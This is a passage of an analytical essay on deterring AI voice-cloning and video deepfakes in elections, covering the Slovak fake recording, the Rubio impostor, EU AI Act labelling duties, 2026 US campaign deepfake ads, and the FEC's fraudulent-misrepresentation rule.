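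When Maryland passed its ban in May 2026, Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* said that the administration and some Republicans in Congress were still seeking to pre-empt state laws. Congress does not appear to have passed a pre-emption law by early December. Private plaintiffs brought all the challenges in California, Minnesota and Montana, and the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over an election-deepfake law.

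A federal ban on state AI regulation would probably have little effect on a case like Kramer's, because neither the criminal charges nor the FCC's fine depended on a state AI law. New Hampshire's newer deepfake statutes would be more vulnerable to such a ban.

Before the midterms, House Democrats said they would push for a federal law on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won back the House. It could replace the differing state rules with a single standard, but it would face the same First Amendment limits that led a court to strike down a California election deepfake law.

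## Anonymous clips and openly sponsored campaign ads

Investigators found Steve Kramer because each phone company that handled his calls had kept a record of who passed them on. A recording that people copy from one social network to another leaves no such trail, so its maker can stay anonymous. With openly sponsored campaign ads, everyone knows who is responsible, but the ads often break no enforceable law.

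### The fake recording in Slovakia

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording began to circulate of a fabricated conversation between voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. According to the press-freedom group IPI, the imitation Šimečka described buying votes in Roma villages, and listeners also heard how much money Tódová had supposedly received to influence the election.

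Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied that the recording was genuine, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found several signs of AI manipulation. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* describes the recording as a crude assembly of other recordings, edited with AI. Tódová thought at first that nobody could believe it.

Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and one of Slovakia's best-known pro-Kremlin politicians, posted the recording on his Telegram channel that day. AFP's Robert Barca concluded that more than 100,000 people had seen it on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. Others, whom nobody can count, received it in chain emails with a transcript attached. The timing made a correction harder because Slovak law restricts media coverage of election developments just before a vote.

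Writing for the Investigative Centre of Ján Kuciak, a Slovak journalism organisation, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) examined how the recording spread in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, but the people who spread it did not necessarily make it. A Slovak prosecutor decided to investigate, according to the Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Slovakia*. No authority appears to have since publicly named the maker or charged anyone with making it.

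### Whether it changed the result

Šimečka's party led in the exit polls and lost to the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators called this the first election swung by deepfakes. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) dispute this in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, pointing out that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the exit polls probably understated his support. If so, there was no late collapse in support for Šimečka's party that the recording could explain.

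They also list older reasons for Fico's victory, including years of pro-Russian disinformation, anger over energy costs and refugees, and very low trust in institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. A recording about vote-buying may have mostly confirmed what listeners already believed.

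The margin of victory supports their doubts. Fico's party won by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes, which is more than the audience AFP could confirm. To decide the election, the recording would have had to change the minds of an implausible share of that audience, unless it spread much further through Telegram and email, which is possible. De Nadal and Jančárik are equally sceptical of researchers who dismiss deepfakes on the grounds that few people see misinformation. The recording may have changed some votes, but the available evidence cannot show how many.

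Doubt about a fake recording's effect on voters matters less for deterrence than it may seem, because New Hampshire's voter-suppression law punishes an attempt even if nobody stays home. The more basic problem in Slovakia was that investigators had nobody to charge.

### The Rubio impostor

In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor. The impostor used text messages, voicemail and the encrypted app Signal, according to a State Department cable of 3 July described by Fortune (2025). The Signal account's display name looked like an email address but wasn't a working one. ASIS International reported that US authorities had not identified the impostor but suspected that he or she wanted access to information or accounts.

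The FBI had warned in May of a similar campaign of texts and voice messages impersonating senior officials, according to Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams* (2025). Democrats on a House committee wrote to the State Department to ask who was behind the Rubio messages, but no one appears to have been arrested.

American law already has many penalties for this. For example, impersonating a federal officer to obtain something of value is a crime, with or without AI. The Truth in Caller ID Act probably would not apply, because it excludes messages between users of the same internet messaging service, and a false Signal name is not a false phone number. But even under a perfect statute, the chance of punishment, Becker's *p*, would stay close to zero until someone identified the impostor.

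Signal is also poorly suited to gatekeeper liability. It cannot read its users' messages, so it could not have recognised the fake voice, whereas Voice Broadcasting had Kramer's recording before it placed any calls.

### What EU law now requires

When whoever made a clip is unknown, the law can still impose duties on the vendor whose software produced the voice and on the platform where people heard it. The European Union now imposes some duties on both. Its AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires vendors to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses the software to make a deepfake must visibly or audibly disclose that it is one.

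These duties began on 2 August 2026. Content made before August 2026 needs no label. Vendors whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The Slovak recording would count as a deepfake under these rules. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) includes among its examples a cloned-voice conversation between a newspaper podcast's presenters and a guest. Under the guidelines, a clip can be a deepfake even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone, so Kramer's explanation that he was warning the public would be no defence to a charge of failing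 to label one.

| Participant | What EU law requires | Main gap for an anonymous clip |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Mark the audio as artificial | The mark need not identify the customer |
| Person who makes the clip | Disclose that it is a deepfake | Personal, non-professional use is exempt |
| Large social network | Assess and reduce the risks its service creates, under the Digital Services Act | No liability under the AI Act for carrying someone else's deepfake |
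| Private messaging service | No duty to label users' deepfakes | It may be unable to see what users send |

The exemption for personal use is the widest gap. The Commission says the Act does not cover a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A paid propagandist must label a deepfake, even from outside the EU if they direct it at people there, but has no reason to comply if they expect to stay anonymous.

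The vendor's mark is more useful because it does not depend on the maker's honesty. If the Slovak recording had carried one, Denník N and AFP could have given voters firmer proof within hours that the voices were artificial. But a prosecutor would still have needed the vendor's account records to identify the maker, and there might have been none if the maker had run a downloaded model on a home computer.

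Platforms that only carry a deepfake are not liable under the AI Act, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the vendor's mark. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that their duties come from the Digital Services Act, which requires them to limit the spread of illegal synthetic content. Those duties had applied to Facebook and Instagram for about a month when the Slovak recording appeared, but it still reached more than 130,000 people. A separate EU regulation has required political ads to name their sponsors since October 2025, but people who post anonymous smears are unlikely to comply.

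A platform can act against an account without knowing who runs it. In October 2026 X announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected influence operations linked to Iran, Russia and China (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). Suspensions limit a campaign's audience but barely punish its operators, who can open new accounts, much as Carpenter could have gone to another voice-cloning company.

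### Ads with a sponsor's name on them

American campaigns have meanwhile begun openly making deepfakes of their opponents. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, published an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, repeating "every day gets better for us", a remark he had made to a reporter about the government shutdown. A small on-screen label disclosed the use of AI.

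Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, went further in August 2026. He posted a video on X in which an AI-generated version of Rebecca Cooke, his Democratic opponent, said she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to "every illegal alien". Cooke had said neither. Walker reports that her lawyers singled out this video in a cease-and-desist letter, and that Van Orden's reply included a duck wearing a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt.

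In the Texas Senate race, an ad from the Republican nominee, Ken Paxton, mixed real statements by his opponent, James Talarico, with inaccurate ones. This may mislead people more effectively than complete fabrication, because viewers who recognise one genuine quotation have a reason to believe the next. The ad does not appear to have led to legal action. Dan Patrick's ad in the Texas lieutenant governor's race was sillier, showing Vikki Goodwin at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas", but it was the subject of a criminal complaint under state law.

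Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Poynter count reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90% of the ads. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026).

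Many of those undisclosed videos were probably harmless and lawful, since some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage and not every state requires a label. Labels may also achieve less than supporters hope. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that these ads can be effective even when viewers know they are fake.

Van Orden and Paxton are easy to identify, have campaign funds, knew what they were publishing, and could have avoided the harm at no expense by not publishing it. On those four of the five tests for choosing whom to penalise, they are better targets than anyone in the New Hampshire case except perhaps the dialling companies. The fifth test, whether a wrongdoer can bypass them, hardly applies because they are themselves the wrongdoers, if anyone is.

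It is hard to find a wrong in these ads that the law can punish. They involve no false caller ID, and they need nobody's consent if they appear on television or X. Voter-suppression laws do not fit because the ads attack an opponent's politics and do not tell anyone to stay home. That mostly leaves state deepfake laws, which have fared badly in court, and defamation.

A defamation claim would fit the Cooke video better than the Schumer one. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a writer who deliberately alters a public figure's words can be liable if the change materially alters their meaning. Van Orden's video showed Cooke saying words she had never said. The Republican committee used Schumer's own words, so he would have to argue that the fake footage and missing context changed what they meant. Either defendant could argue that viewers understood the video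 as a joke. Neither case would probably finish before an election.

### The Federal Election Commission's position

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign-finance law, received a petition in 2023 to write rules for such ads, along with more than 2,000 public comments. It voted on 19 September 2024 not to start a rulemaking, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). Instead, it issued guidance saying that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses.

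The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) describes the two parts of the ban. The first forbids federal candidates and their employees or agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The second forbids anyone from pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to ask for money. Each part also forbids the people it covers from knowingly and wilfully joining in such a fraud, so someone who helps with the first kind is covered only if they are a federal candidate or a candidate's employee or agent.

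| Conduct | Whether the ban applies |
|---|---|
| A candidate secretly sends a damaging message in a cloned voice, as if from an opponent's campaign | Yes |
| A scammer uses a candidate's cloned voice to collect donations | Yes |
| A candidate shows a fake opponent in an ad that names the candidate as sponsor | Doubtful |
| A party committee or super PAC does the same | Probably not, unless it acts as a candidate's agent or asks for money in the opponent's name |
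| A consultant acts alone and asks for no money, as Kramer says he did | Probably not |

The third row matters most for the 2026 ads. A candidate who puts their own name on an ad is not obviously claiming to speak for the opponent, even if the opponent appears to be speaking in it. Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the commission in 2024, cited comments arguing that the statute covers false claims of campaign authority, not false statements in general. That is the more natural reading of the text. Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard, both Democrats, called the guidance an important and bipartisan step (*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*). The guidance is not binding and creates no new duties.

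The ban applies most clearly to the people who are hardest to catch. In October 2026 the FBI warned that scammers were using candidates' identities to fraudulently solicit contributions, with AI tools that could produce convincing voices. The second part of the ban covers this conduct, but the FEC would have to find the scammers before it could enforce the ban against them.

For most of the period since 2024, the commission had too few members to penalise anyone. It needs four to approve enforcement actions, and it fell below that number in spring 2025 after two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat. Another Republican left that autumn. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) reported that only Broussard and Lindenbaum remained during the midterms.

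By December 2026, the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of which were close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties (Greenwood 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). A Senate committee approved two Republican nominees to the commission in a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was expected to vote on them on the evening of 7 December.

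Two new members would restore the quorum but would not make the commission a strong enforcer. Enforcement requires four votes, so a commission of two Democrats and two Republicans can act only when all of them agree. The commission has also lost many experienced staff. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* judged it plausible that the agency would not rule on some current disputes until 2029 or later. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department can still prosecute campaign-finance crimes without an FEC quorum.

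### Whether a campaign should answer for its consultant

A candidate can disown a covert operation more easily than an official ad, because federal law requires candidates to state in their television and radio ads that they approved them. Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips's presidential campaign, which stood to gain if Biden's supporters stayed home. The campaign denounced the calls and said it had paid him for ballot-access work. Kramer says the campaign knew nothing about the calls.

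Under ordinary agency principles, that denial is a good defence if it is true. An employer or client is responsible for work done on its behalf and within the authority it has given. This is how a magistrate judge could hold Kramer responsible for calls the dialling companies placed on his orders. But a contract to work on ballot access in New York does not authorise a fake call to voters in New Hampshire. A client can also become responsible by adopting an unauthorised act afterwards, but the Phillips campaign repudiated the call.

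The first part of the FEC's rule applies to a candidate's agents. If Kramer was not acting for Phillips, as the denial states, that part covers neither Kramer nor the campaign.

The European Commission draws a comparable line. A company that hires freelancers to make a deepfake under its responsibility and control must make sure the deepfake is labeled. That duty doesn't apply to a company that only commissions an ad and doesn't decide whether or how the agency uses AI, which gives clients some reason not to ask how an agency works.

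A stricter rule would make the campaign liable for anything its consultant did to help it win, even if the campaign did not know about it. This rule has some appeal because a campaign often has more money than a consultant, chooses whom to hire, and may benefit from the fraud. It would also lead campaigns to check consultants' records and supervise them more closely.

But the Phillips case shows the drawback of making clients pay for a consultant's scheme even when they didn't know about it. Kramer says he paid for the calls himself, and there is no public evidence that he used the campaign's money or told anyone there. Closer supervision of his ballot-access work would not have revealed the calls. Such a rule would also let a rogue or hostile consultant damage a campaign by taking a job with it. And a campaign that has just lost may have little money left, so an enforcer might be unable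 to collect.

A better rule would tie the client's liability to work it commissioned. It could require a campaign that orders calls or ads to approve the final recording, obtain written consent from anyone whose voice an AI system imitates, and keep both on file. If the campaign skipped those steps and the consultant used a fake voice, ignorance would be no defence. As in Shavell's analysis, a proper check would free the client from liability. The check would take little extra work, since a campaign should listen to its own ads before they run.

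Such a rule would not make the Phillips campaign liable on the known facts. It would have more effect on a campaign that tells a consultant to lower an opponent's turnout and deliberately avoids learning how the consultant does it.
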